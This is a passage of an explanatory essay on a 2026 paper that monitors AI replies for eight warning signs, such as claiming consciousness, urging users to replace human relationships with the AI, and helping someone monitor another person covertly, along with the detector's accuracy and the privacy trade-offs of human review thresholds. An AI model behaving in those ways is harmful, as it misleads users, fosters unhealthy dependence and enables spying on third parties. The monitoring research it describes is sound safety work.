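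*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking only at the AI's replies instead of measuring the user. Its eight warning signs include claiming to be conscious, encouraging a user to replace human relationships with the AI, and helping someone to monitor another person without permission. The best version used a lightweight classifier to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to check them. Its precision was 86% and its recall was 76%, averaged over the eight signs. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the classifier cut the number of language-model checks by 97.1%.

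The 86% would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers tried to provoke the behaviour, and still only 2.7% of the labels in their dataset were positive. They also chose the replies for human checking partly to include enough positive cases, and only one person labelled them.

Reviewing the model's replies instead of scoring users lets a company fix the problems it finds. If the model keeps helping people spy on their partners, the company can retrain it without deciding which users are dangerous. But this doesn't fully protect privacy, because a reply often reveals what the user asked. It also misses users who reveal a plan and get a sensible refusal. If the company added up bad replies for each account, the total would be a user risk score.

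A company can let reviewers read only the chats that score above a risk threshold, which is roughly what OpenAI does now. This spares most users from having a stranger read their chats, but nobody reads the threats that score below the threshold. A company could justify a lower threshold if reviewers first saw a short extract with the user's name removed, and opened the rest only if the extract was alarming. But fiction is harder to recognise in a short extract, so a reviewer should see the surrounding conversation before anyone bans the user or calls the police.
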